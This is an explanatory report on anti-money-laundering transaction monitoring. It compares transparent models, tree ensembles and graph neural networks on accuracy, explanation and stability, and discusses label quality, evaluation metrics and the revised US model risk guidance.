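# Interpretable Models and Graph Neural Networks in Anti-Money-Laundering Transaction Monitoring: Accuracy, Explanation and Stability

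## How banks monitor transactions and how detection models are scored

Money laundering is the process of making the proceeds of crime look like lawful money. Descriptions usually divide it into placement, in which the money enters the financial system; layering, in which its owners move and mix it to hide where it came from; and integration, in which they spend or invest it in ways that look ordinary. *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* (Deprez, Vanderschueren and colleagues, 2025) quotes a United Nations estimate that 2% to 5% of world output, or about $2 trillion, is laundered every year.

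The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets the international standards, requires banks to know who their customers are and to monitor and report suspicious behaviour (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2022, *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*). Transaction monitoring is the screening of customers' payments for signs of laundering or other financial crime, and many banks still use fixed if-then rules to do it. Researchers have tried increasingly complex statistical models, up to neural networks that score an account partly by the accounts it transacts with, and they often report better detection. Whether a bank should adopt such a model depends on how much accuracy it gains, whether the people who act on the output can understand it, and whether the output is stable from month to month.

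### From a payment to a report

*Scalable Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering* (2018) gives three examples of what a US bank's threshold rules catch: single transactions above $10,000, near misses of $9,999, and five transfers of $2,000 into one account within a day. The $10,000 figure comes from US law, which requires banks to report every cash transaction above that amount. Launderers respond by splitting large sums into small ones. A rule either raises an alert or does not, while a statistical model gives the account or payment a score, ideally an estimate of the probability that the bank ought to report it. The system then raises an alert when the score passes a threshold that the bank has chosen. Alerts from both rules and models go to a human analyst and follow the same process from there.

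The bank may use an outside contractor for the first review and have a second-level analyst decide which flags go on to headquarters. The analyst looks at the account's history and at what the bank knows about the customer's income or business. They may also ask the customer what the money was for. US agencies confirmed in a joint statement of September 2026 that banks may ask this, provided they reveal nothing about any report they file (summarised in Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). If the $10,000 leaves for another bank, the analyst can usually follow it no further, because each bank sees only its own customers' transactions.

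The analyst then writes up a conclusion, and a final decision-maker, either one person or a committee, closes the case or files a suspicious activity report, which confidentially tells the authorities that the bank suspects a crime. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, the bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot name a suspect. (The BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law in this field.) This period begins only when a review has given the bank reason for suspicion, not when the system flags the activity. The bank has no duty to confirm that a crime took place, which is a matter for the police, and FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment".

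*Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 US banks by their industry body, the Bank Policy Institute, counted about 16 million alerts and over 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017, roughly one report for every 25 alerts. This ratio is only a rough guide to how often an alert mattered, because the figures are old and several alerts can feed one report. Jensen and Iosifidis, one of whom worked at the Danish bank Spar Nord, write that over 98% of alerts are false alarms in some systems.

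### Who reads the output

The analyst needs more than a score such as 0.93. They need to know which payments, counterparties and dates raised the score for this particular alert, in a form they can check against the account records and reuse in the report's narrative.

A validator, who had no part in building the system, must judge the whole method, including the kinds of laundering it would miss. For example, the FFIEC notes that a filter for split cash deposits that reacts only to daily totals above $10,000 will miss the most common form, in which the totals stay just below that line. Auditors look more at records, to see who changed a threshold, who approved the change, and whether staff followed the bank's own procedures. Supervisory examiners may sample individual decisions, but they mostly assess the process, and they expect management to be able to explain its filters and thresholds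 and why they suit the bank's risks.

None of these readers normally learns whether the reported customer was a criminal. In *Testimony of John Court*, Court (2026) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that examiners may not even know how the police used a report. Court is general counsel of the Bank Policy Institute and was arguing for lighter examinations, but the point about information does not depend on that aim, and it is directly relevant to the data that models learn from.

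### Why the labels are poor

Supervised models are trained and tested on past cases labelled illicit or legitimate. Ideally the labels would come from court findings, but court-confirmed cases are too rare, so most researchers train their models to predict whether a bank was suspicious enough to file a suspicious activity report (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026, *Beyond Defensive Reporting*). Banks also have reason to file reports when they have little suspicion, because they face penalties for failing to report and hardly any for reporting too much. A Law Commission review in Britain found institutions reporting mainly to show compliance.

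It is hard to measure how often suspicious activity reports lead to proof of a crime. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the US agency that collects the reports, counts 4.8 million of them and 2,795 convictions in FBI cases linked to some type of bank report. These figures don't give a conviction rate for the reports, because the convictions come from one agency, many of the reports behind them date from earlier years, and a report can help an investigation without leading to a conviction. At the criminal investigation arm of the US tax authority, 11.7% of new investigations began with a filing by a bank or other reporting business, and 88.6% had a main subject with at least one such filing. The US audit office, GAO, has called for a consistent method of tracking the results of efforts against illicit finance.

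The outcomes that banks do learn arrive late. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) notes that banks rarely learn what became of a report and that official investigations can take months. If a model trained on data up to June uses labels that reached the bank in September, it has information that nobody had in June. This is a form of leakage, and it will make the test results look too good. Researchers usually guard against it with a temporal split, which means training on earlier data and testing on later data, but the split works fully only if they also exclude labels that arrived after the training cutoff.

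The largest gap is among customers whom no system ever flagged. Goldar and colleagues studied claims at a large Norwegian insurer, which resolves 99.9% of claims without investigation and treats them as legitimate. Their data contained 148 laundering cases and about 2.5 million uninvestigated claims. Banks are in a similar position, and the usual practice of labelling unexamined customers as clean trains a model to miss the same cases as the system it should replace.

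Training only on alerts that analysts examined avoids this, but Jensen and Iosifidis show that two conditions must hold before such a model can judge everyone else. The old system's decision to flag must carry no information about guilt beyond what the model's inputs already contain, and every type of customer who might be laundering must have had some chance of being flagged. A fixed threshold rule breaks the second condition because customers who stay below the threshold are never flagged.

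In practice, researchers compromise on labels. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a Norwegian bank data set, assembled by Jullum and colleagues, with 16,192 transactions that no system had flagged, 14,932 that staff dismissed after a brief look, 1,260 that they dismissed after a thorough one, and 750 that the bank reported. Only the reported transactions count as illicit, and including the unflagged ones improved the model. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), on money mules (people who let criminals use their accounts), takes its positive labels from police seizure orders and cases that investigators confirmed. These are stronger evidence than a filed report, but weaker than a court verdict. The data cover only 2,115 customers, and the builders drew extra negatives from unlabelled customers until there were five for each positive. *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental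 and Distributed Graph Modeling* (2026) looks for unusual patterns without using labels, arguing that labels are so scarce and subjective that supervised learning is almost infeasible. That seems too strong, since Jensen and Iosifidis found some evidence in the literature that supervised methods do better, though they warn that the studies are few and hard to compare.

### Precision, recall and the rarity of crime

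At any threshold, each payment falls into one of four groups. Illicit payments that raise an alert are true positives (TP) and those that slip through are false negatives (FN); legitimate payments that raise an alert are false positives (FP) and the rest are true negatives (TN). The common measures follow from these counts:

- Precision, the share of flagged cases that are illicit, is TP / (TP + FP).
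- Recall, the share of illicit cases that the system flags, is TP / (TP + FN).
- F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
- The false positive rate, the share of legitimate cases that the system flags, is FP / (FP + TN).

If 0.1% of one million payments are illicit, a model with 70% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 700 of the 1,000 illicit payments and also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate ones. Analysts therefore receive 10,690 alerts, of which 700 are for illicit payments, so precision is about 6.5% and F1 is about 0.12. Accuracy, the share of payments that the model classifies correctly, is 99.0%, but a model that never raises an alert would score 99.9%.

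Researchers often prefer a measure that covers every threshold at once. The best known is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen illicit payment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its weakness in this field comes from its ingredients. Recall concerns only illicit payments and the false positive rate only legitimate ones, so neither reacts when crime becomes rarer. Precision does. With the same model, at the same point on the same curve, one million payments give these results:

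| Illicit share | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70,000 | 9,000 | 88.6% |
| 1% | 7,000 | 9,900 | 41.4% |
| 0.1% | 700 | 9,990 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 70 | 9,999 | 0.7% |

AUROC can also barely change when a model improves in a way that analysts would notice at once. In the 0.1% case, a better model might keep 70% recall but cut false alerts from 9,990 to 700, which would raise precision to 50% and lower the false positive rate from 1% to 0.07%. If the ROC curve is drawn with straight lines from each model's single point to the two corners, the area rises only from about 0.845 to 0.850. Nearly all of the area comes from thresholds at which the bank would have to flag a large part of its customers' payments.

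AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, suits rare events better, and Jensen and Iosifidis recommend that curve for severely imbalanced data. A random ranking has an AUPRC of about the share of illicit cases in the data, here 0.001, so a score of 0.3 is strong on this data but barely better than random on data in which a quarter of the cases are illicit. Precision and F1 also rise with the illicit share. If a researcher tested the model above on a sample with five legitimate payments for each illicit one, its precision would be 93%. The scores also depend on whether the bank raises alerts on payments, accounts or customers, because the illicit share differs among them.

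A bank with a fixed number of analysts may care most about what it finds near the top of the list. Goldar and colleagues measured this with a weighted average of recall when staff can review the top 2%, 4% and 6% of claims, with half the weight on 4%. Their best model captured nearly two-thirds of laundering cases within that range. However, FFIEC tells examiners that a bank should not tailor its alert volume solely to its existing staff.

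All these measures assume that the labels are correct. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) presents a detection system and tests it on simulated payments. The simulation confirms only 14.5% of criminal payments, and it confirms evasive variants about half as often as standard ones. If the 14.5% rate applied to the worked example, only about 100 of the 700 true alerts would count as correct, and measured precision would drop from 6.5% to just under 1% with no change in the model. A uniform loss of labels would affect competing models equally, but the lower rate for evasive schemes penalises whichever model is best at finding them.

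### Interpretability and explainability

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, distinguishes explainability from interpretability, two terms that people often use as synonyms. Explainability is the extent to which a person can get an explanation of why a model produced its output. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand the model's inner workings, and so how it arrived at that output. Under these definitions, every interpretable model is explainable, but an explainable model may not be interpretable.

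Other bodies define these terms differently. US banking agencies define explainability as how an AI approach uses its inputs to produce outputs, which is close to what the Institute's paper calls interpretability. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority defines explainability as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. The US standards agency NIST reverses the paper's usage, using explainability for how a model reaches an output and interpretability for why. A bank's promise of an "explainable" model is therefore unclear unless the bank states which definition it is using.

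A transparent model is one whose whole calculation a person can follow, such as a short rule list, a logistic regression or an additive model, which sums a separate effect for each input. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can grasp only about seven rules or nodes at a time, so a decision tree with hundreds of branches is not transparent in practice. Other models need a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. SHAP, for example, divides the score among the inputs. Global explanations describe the model's general behaviour, and local explanations describe a single output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues associate global explanations with developers, validators and regulators, and local ones with customers who want to know why a bank refused them credit. In transaction monitoring, reports are confidential, so the analyst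 needs the local explanation instead of the customer.

A post hoc explanation can also be wrong. An analyst may find it plausible even when it has low faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used.

### Stability, and two different gaps

Stability is how little a model's scores, accuracy or explanations change, and its sense depends on what causes the change. One cause is retraining. A bank that retrains the same model with a different random starting point or a new sample of customers may get the same recall from different alerts. In the worked example, two versions that each catch 700 of the 1,000 illicit payments could have as few as 400 of them in common. Another cause is a small change in the input, such as a slightly different amount or one missing payment. This can change the score, and sometimes it changes the explanation drastically while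 the score barely moves.

When practitioners talk about stability, they most often mean stability over time. *AMLgentex* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025), a project with staff from the Swedish banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank, lists natural changes in payment networks and deliberate adaptation by criminals as separate challenges. Labels drift too. At the Norwegian insurer, staff applied the internal code for one class of suspicious claims more often over the years, so a model could learn to recognise the period instead of the behaviour. A model may be stable in one sense and unstable in another. For example, a fixed rule never changes with retraining, but criminals can learn its threshold.

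People comparing "simple" and "complex" models tend to treat two separate steps as one. The first is from transparent models to tree ensembles, which are random forests or gradient-boosted models that combine hundreds of decision trees. A tree ensemble is simpler than a graph neural network, but nobody can read a whole ensemble, so a bank gives up transparency at this step. The second is from tree ensembles to graph neural networks, which combine an account's data with data from connected accounts, and transformers, which use attention weights to learn which other items in a sequence or graph matter for each item. After this step, a customer's score also depends on other customers' data, so an explanation has to cover neighbours and payments as well as the customer's own record.

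Merging the gaps also makes the evidence on accuracy hard to interpret. If a graph neural network beats a logistic regression by ten points, a tree ensemble might have gained nine of them. Any model can also use network data through graph features, which are numbers that describe an account's place in the payment network, such as how many other accounts pay into it. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a study of an Italian factoring firm in which Colladon and Remondi used such features in a logistic regression. A comparison that gives the graph neural network the payment network but gives the tree ensemble only account totals therefore cannot separate the value of the network data from the value of the neural network.

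## How simple models and graph neural networks work, and what theory says about the gap

Suppose an account O sends $9,000 to each of three intermediaries, A, B and C. A day later each intermediary keeps $200 and sends $8,800 on to a destination account, D. This known laundering pattern, or typology, is called scatter-gather. D ends up with $26,400 of O's money, although O never paid D directly and no payment reached $10,000.

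Suppose a timber merchant, M, receives $8,800 from each of three builders, who were each paid $9,000 the day before by three unrelated clients, one per builder. M and D have the same number of payers, the same amounts and the same timing. They differ only two steps back, where D's money has one source and M's has three. Whether a model can tell them apart depends on both the data it uses and how complicated it is.

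### Rules, logistic regression and additive models

The threshold rule "alert on any payment above $10,000" catches none of the six payments in the laundering scheme. A bank could add a rule for accounts that receive more than $25,000 in two days from at least three payers. This rule would flag D and also M, and the analyst would know exactly why in both cases.

Logistic regression turns several numbers into a probability:

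z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The x's are inputs, and training picks the weights b that best fit past labels. One useful input is fan-in, the number of different accounts that pay into an account. Suppose training produces z = −6 + 1.0 × (fan-in) + 0.5 × (dollars received, in units of $10,000). D has a fan-in of 3 and received 2.64 units, so z is −1.68 and p is about 16%. Each intermediary gets about 1% and O about 0.2%. Anyone can redo this on paper and see from the fan-in weight that one more payer multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. M has the same inputs as D, so it also gets 16%.

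Each weight describes a straight line, which often fits badly. A payment of $9,500 can be more suspicious than one of $12,000, because launderers aim just below the reporting limit. An additive model replaces each line with a curve:

z = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

The explainable boosting machine is a widely used generalized additive model, which fits a separate curve for each input. It builds each curve from many small decision trees that use one input at a time, and it cycles through the inputs so that no single input dominates. It can also include a few terms for pairs of inputs. An account's score is the sum of the curves' heights at its input values, plus any pair terms. The bank can plot every curve, so the model stays transparent even when a curve shows higher risk for amounts just below $10,000.

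### Tree ensembles

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether fan-in is at least 3, then whether the average payment is between $8,000 and $10,000, then whether the money left within two days. Each path through the tree combines several conditions, whereas an additive model combines inputs only in the few pairs it includes. A single tree is often unreliable, so a random forest trains hundreds of trees and averages their outputs. Each tree is trained on a random resample of the data and chooses from a random subset of the inputs at each test.

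Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, and each new tree corrects the running total:

Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + η × treeₘ(x)

The total F plays the role of z in the logistic formula, and η is a small step size. For a yes-or-no label, each new tree is trained to predict the difference between the label and the current probability. If D is illicit, M is legitimate, and both currently have a probability of 16%, the next tree's target is +0.84 for D and −0.16 for M. But D and M have the same inputs, so they follow the same path through every tree and get the same score. If no other accounts shared their inputs, the model would settle at 50% for both.

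Most studies of money laundering use the programs XGBoost and LightGBM for this. Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented the random forest, granted that doctors could not interpret "a black box containing fifty trees hooked together", as Rudin (2025) recounts in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*.

### Message passing

A graph neural network treats accounts as nodes and payments as arrows between them, and it updates each account's data with data from its neighbours. Egressy, von Niederhäusern and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Powerful Graph Neural Networks for Directed Multigraphs*, write one round of this as:

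aₜ(v) = AGG({hₜ₋₁(u) : u pays v})

hₜ(v) = UPDATE(hₜ₋₁(v), aₜ(v))

Here hₜ(v) is the state of account v after t rounds, a list of numbers that starts as the account's own data. AGG combines the states of the accounts that pay v, using a function that ignores their order, such as a sum or a maximum. UPDATE is a small trained neural network. Each message can also include the payment's amount, currency and time. Each layer performs one round, so a two-layer network uses data from accounts up to two payments away.

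The calculation can be done by hand if every account starts with the number 1, AGG is a sum, and UPDATE adds that sum to the account's own number. The table includes a shop with three customers who have received nothing themselves.

| Account | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin O | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each intermediary | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Destination D | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Shop | 1 | 4 | 7 |
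| Timber merchant M | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The first round gives D the number 4, which reflects only its fan-in, a feature the logistic regression already had. The second round separates D from the shop because D's payers have payers of their own. It does not separate D from M, because each of their payers has exactly one payer, and the numbers don't show whether an account's payers all share the same one.

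Further rounds of message passing would not help. Egressy and colleagues cite a proof that standard message passing can distinguish no more than the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, which repeatedly relabels each node according to its own label and those of its neighbours. Jaume and Nguyen (2019) show in *edGNN* that a suitable network can match the test when edges have directions and labels.

### Reverse messages, port numbers and edge updates

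O's number never changes in the table because messages travel only in the direction of the money, so the model cannot count the payments an account sends. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) give a case where this matters in their paper on *GRANDE*, a model from the payments company Ant Group. An account of unknown status pays two known fraudsters and also pays the account under examination. This should raise suspicion about both the payer and the account under examination, but no message travels back from the fraudsters to the payer.

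Reverse message passing keeps two separate totals, one over the accounts that pay v and one over the accounts that v pays, and UPDATE uses both. This preserves the difference between paying and receiving, which treating every payment as a two-way link would lose. In a test by Egressy and colleagues on simulated bank payments, reverse message passing raised training time from about half an hour to three and a half hours.

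Port numbering lets a model tell whether several payments came from the same account. Without it, a sum over payments gives the same result whether one customer pays a shop ten times or ten customers pay once each. Account numbers would solve this, but a model can memorise the numbers of known criminals, which doesn't help with new accounts. Port numbering instead numbers each account's payers 1, 2, 3 and so on by the date of their first payment, and gives all payments from the same payer the same number. The largest number is then the fan-in, the number of different payers. The accounts that each account pays are numbered in the same way.

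*Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature with the same name differently, as the rank of a payment among all payments at an account. Ten payments from one customer therefore get ten different ranks, and the largest rank is the number of payments, not the number of payers.

Edge updates give each payment its own state, which helps when the bank wants to score payments instead of accounts. In the version by Shahbazi and colleagues, a small neural network recomputes the payment's state in every round from its previous state and the new states of the two accounts. Wu and colleagues go further and let payments that share an account exchange messages directly, with a label for how the directions of the two payments relate at that account.

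### What Egressy and colleagues prove

Reverse messages still cannot separate D from M if the innocent network is slightly larger. Suppose three clients each hire three builders, and each client's builders buy from the same three merchants, one builder per merchant. Three copies of the laundering scheme have matching numbers of accounts, with three origins, nine intermediaries and three destinations. In both networks, the accounts at the top pay three others, those in the middle receive once and pay once, and those at the bottom receive from three. Corresponding accounts therefore have identical states in every round. Port numbers do not help either if the payments happen to fall in a matching order.

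The network also needs an ego ID, a mark on the one account under examination. Egressy and colleagues prove that ego IDs, port numbers and reverse messages together let a network give every connected account a unique ID. The proof assigns IDs outwards from the marked account, which in the example is D, with ID 1. Each of D's payers gets D's ID followed by a digit, which is the number of accounts (5) plus the payer's port number, so A becomes 16, B becomes 17 and C becomes 18. In the next round O receives three proposals formed the same way, 166, 176 and 186, and keeps the smallest. M's three clients would receive one proposal each and so have three different IDs. Two more rounds carry this information back to D or M, which then have different states.

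Earlier theory implies that a sufficiently powerful network can detect any pattern of directed payments if every account has its own ID. The guarantees for weaker designs are narrower. Summing reverse messages is enough to count outgoing payments, and using port numbers and taking a maximum is enough for fan-in. The proofs do not cover edge updates.

Egressy and colleagues tested this on random networks of 8,192 accounts in which the patterns occur by chance. The scores below are F1 in percent for GIN, a standard graph neural network, with the additions made one after another.

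| Version | Pays more than three accounts | Scatter-gather destination | Member of a six-account cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming messages only | 35.9 | 69.3 | 48.6 |
| With reverse messages | 95.3 | 65.8 | 71.2 |
| With port numbers too | 99.2 | 67.8 | 75.0 |
| With ego IDs too | 99.3 | 97.4 | 84.2 |

The middle column fits the theory well, because the score jumps only when all three additions are present. However, the task is much easier than real monitoring. About a third of the accounts are scatter-gather destinations, so a model that flagged every account would score 49%.

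The theorem also concerns what a network could compute with the right weights, which training may not find. Unique random account numbers give a network the same power in theory, but when Egressy and colleagues added them to the plain GIN, its scatter-gather score fell slightly, to 66.0%. D needs four rounds, while the networks they ran on simulated bank data had two layers and sampled 100 neighbours at each step. On that data, ego IDs brought no significant gain on top of the other two additions, though Egressy and colleagues say more layers might change this.

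### Attention and transformers

Attention replaces the plain sum, which treats all neighbours equally, with a weighted sum. In the transformer version that Wu and colleagues use, the network computes a match score s between account v and each neighbour u. It multiplies their states by learned matrices, takes the dot product and divides by the square root of the number of entries in a state. The weight of u is e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all of v's neighbours. If D's match scores with A, B and C are 2, 1 and 1, the weights are 58%, 21% and 21%, so A's data gets the most weight in D's new state.

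A transformer can also work on a single customer's payment history, weighting all the other payments when it processes each one. Given only D's history, it has the same limit as the random forest, because O does not appear in that history.

Attention weights add up to 100%, so if all payers look alike, an attention network computes the same result for three payers as for thirty. On the random networks of Egressy and colleagues, an attention network scored 10.3% at picking out accounts with more than three incoming payments, while the sum-based GIN scored 99.8%. The three additions raised the attention network's score to 98.7%.

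### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for staying with simple models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that people should not use a black box and explain it afterwards if a model that needs no explanation would do. Most of the examples come from criminal justice. In one, a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicts re-arrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system with more than 130 inputs.

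Part of the argument is that a perfectly faithful explanation would reproduce the model, making the model itself unnecessary. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it disagrees with the model in a tenth of cases, the user does not know which cases those are. An explanation may also leave out too much. For example, a map of the pixels that mattered to an image classifier can look the same for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

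Another part concerns the people who use the score, who often know things that are not in the database. With a black box, they cannot tell how much to adjust the score for what they know. If an analyst learned that D's owner had just sold three used cars, she could see from a logistic regression that the model had no input for this and that fan-in drove the score.

All this would matter less if black boxes were much more accurate, but Rudin denies that they generally are. For tables whose columns have a clear meaning, she argues, complex models are often not significantly more accurate than simple ones once the data has been carefully prepared. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. A readable model helped the team find errors in the data, which improved accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did.

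Rudin also answers the objection that criminals can game a transparent model. She argues that if a system measures the right thing, gaming it means actually improving, as when someone raises a credit score by paying debts. This argument applies poorly to laundering, since a launderer who keeps each payment at $9,000 to avoid detection is still laundering money. A better reply is that a bank can keep a model secret from customers and still let its own analysts and validators read it.

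### Many equally good models

Rudin's explanation for the missing trade-off is the Rashomon effect, which Breiman named after Kurosawa's film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all models in a class F whose average loss (a measure of error) on the training data is close to that of the best one, f*:

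R(θ) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}

If this set is large, it probably contains a simple model. The main theorem of Semenova and colleagues needs two conditions. Every model in the set must have a simple model within some distance δ, and a small change in a model must cause only a small change in its loss. The set then contains at least as many simple models as there are separate balls of radius δ that fit inside it. In a smaller result, they treat the simple models as a random sample of the complex ones, although they admit that nobody would choose simple models at random. With 100,000 complex models of which 1% are good, a sample of 526 simple models is enough to give a 99% probability that the best of them comes close to the best complex model. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must have 5,156.

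Noise makes the set large because nobody can predict perfectly when the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, so many different models end up about equally good. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), analysts also respond to noisy labels by limiting themselves to simpler models, and a larger share of those models performs well. In the 2025 essay, Rudin contrasts this with image recognition, where a picture of a chair always shows a chair and neural networks easily outperform simpler models.

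Breiman drew the opposite conclusion, that accuracy generally required complexity. Bruce Hoadley, who built credit scoring models at the company Fair Isaac, told him that an additive scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights, and Breiman called this an exception. Rudin answers that Breiman compared black boxes only with linear models and with trees from a 1984 algorithm, and that optimised trees and additive models do much better. The evidence for this is good for ordinary tabular data, although Rudin co-wrote most of the theory.

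### Applying the arguments to payment networks

A raw list of payments does not meet Rudin's condition about meaningful features. The columns for each payment are meaningful, but none shows that A, B and C have the same payer, so someone has to compute that first.

The argument from noise also changes, because noise in Rudin's sense depends on the inputs. Bank labels are already noisy, since banks file some reports on thin suspicion, but leaving out inputs can add noise. If D is illicit and M is not, a model that uses only account totals gets identical inputs with different labels, and no algorithm can tell them apart. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that similar scores from many algorithms suggest a large Rashomon set, and therefore that a good simple model exists. On account totals the rule would be correct, because a simple model would match the complex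 ones, but it would not show that all of them are missing the network.

For the same reason, no logistic regression on account totals comes close to a network model that separates D from M, so the condition about distance fails as well. Adding a graph feature can fix this. Let s(v) be the largest number of intermediaries through which any single account has paid v, which is 3 for D and 1 for M. If the logistic regression above also gave 1.5 points for each intermediary after the first, D would rise from 16% to 79% and M would stay at 16%. An analyst could check the reason in the account records. Rudin's argument then applies again, because the connection is now a column in a table.

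Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, notes that a well-known Bitcoin data set already includes 71 columns summarising each transaction's neighbours. These columns stand in for one round of message passing, which limits what a graph network can add.

But hand-made features capture only the patterns someone has thought of. If the launderers add another layer of intermediaries, s(D) drops to 1. A two-layer graph network would also miss the change, but a deeper one could learn the longer pattern from examples, without a new formula. *Provably Powerful Graph Networks* (2019) notes more generally that hand-crafted features may not suit every data set or task. Finding every instance of a pattern can also take a lot of computation.

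Innocent payments also form these patterns. A large employer pays thousands of people who shop at the same supermarket, which gives the supermarket an enormous s(v). Egressy and colleagues conclude that a model must learn combinations of patterns, which they see as a reason to use neural networks. Tree ensembles learn combinations too, and an additive model can include a few pairs of features, such as s(v) and the share of money that passes straight through the intermediaries. But with separate counts for every pattern and size, even a logistic regression soon has more inputs than a person can follow, so graph features can make a model somewhat less transparent.

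The theorems also rest on assumptions that payment data do not fully meet. Semenova and colleagues assume that examples are independent and come from one fixed distribution, but connected accounts share payments and criminals change their methods. The choice of loss also matters more when crime is rare. If 0.1% of payments are illicit and θ is 0.1 percentage points of classification error, the Rashomon set includes a model that never raises an alert. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses this kind of error tolerance and notes that its size depends on the application, but transaction monitoring would need a different performance measure, such as precision at a fixed recall.

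Defenders of graph networks can also reply to Rudin's point about explanations. The proof that an explanation must be wrong somewhere applies to explanations of the whole model, while an explanation of a single alert can be exactly right. Rudin's paper describes models with hundreds of rules in which a single rule fully explains any given case. If an explanation of D's alert points to O, the analyst can confirm in the records that O paid all three intermediaries, provided the accounts are at the same bank. This check helps the analyst more than the validator, who must know whether the model relied on that fact.

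Rashomon sets also weaken the case for explanations. Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one of many equally good models, and two models with nearly the same accuracy can assign opposite effects to the same input, according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). The models may also flag different people. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) treat this as a problem to reduce, partly by correcting regions where models disagree and then condensing the result into a single interpretable model. In 2018, Rudin had called the abundance of good models an advantage because experts can pick the one they understand best. Both views can be right, but a bank that picks a model for readability is also picking which customers to investigate. For neural networks, the bank cannot list all the alternatives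 because computing the exact set is generally infeasible, according to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026).

None of this theory predicts how large either gap is in practice. Rudin suggests that organisations that introduce a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. In monitoring, a fair test would give those interpretable models the graph features too. Egressy and colleagues gave such features to XGBoost and LightGBM, and their best graph network still scored somewhat higher on simulated payments. This is some evidence of a gap between tree ensembles and graph networks. They did not test a logistic regression or an additive model with the same features, so their results do not measure the gap between transparent models and tree ensembles.

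## What supervisors require of monitoring models

A bank that changes its monitoring model has to justify the choice to its supervisors. Most set expectations for how a bank tests, documents and oversees its model, and some add rights for customers affected by the model. Supervisors seldom specify which algorithm to use.

### The US guidance of April 2026

SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on model risk management for fifteen years. Model risk management is a bank's process for documenting, validating, monitoring and governing its models. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in 2011, and the deposit insurer FDIC adopted it in 2017. A 2021 statement explained how it applied to anti-money-laundering systems. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced both documents with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised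 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The OCC withdrew its own handbook booklet on models the same day, as it announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The booklet had been more explicit about explanation than SR 26-2, which treats interpretability only as one of several ways to validate a model. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the booklet called for a decision on whether a model's level of explainability suited its use, and it told examiners to check whether a bank's risk ratings took explainability into account.

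The new guidance counts a quantitative method as a model only if it is complex and uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates from data. The agencies now exclude simple arithmetic, as well as deterministic rule-based processes with no such theory behind their design or use. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) that the 2011 definition did not contain the word "complex".

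They also exclude generative and agentic AI, because both are new and changing fast, but they cover all other AI. Random forests and graph neural networks are therefore covered, as is a transformer that only scores payments, even though most generative systems are also transformers. A language model that drafts the analyst's narrative is excluded, and the bank has to decide through its own governance what controls the model needs. The OCC wrote in April that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including these excluded kinds.

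The guidance then sorts models by risk. Inherent risk rises with a model's complexity and the number of assumptions behind it. Materiality depends on the model's exposure, meaning how much of the bank's business depends on its output, and on its purpose. Models that help a bank meet a regulatory requirement are generally considered riskier in purpose, so a monitoring model ranks high on this factor whatever algorithm it uses.

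Suppose a bank is choosing between a logistic regression and a graph neural network to monitor the same customers. The two models have the same purpose and exposure and differ only in inherent risk. The graph network's developers have more assumptions to defend, such as how many payments back to trace and how many neighbours to sample at each step. The guidance does not rule out the graph network, but the agencies expect the rigour of testing to match complexity and materiality, so the graph network should take more work to validate.

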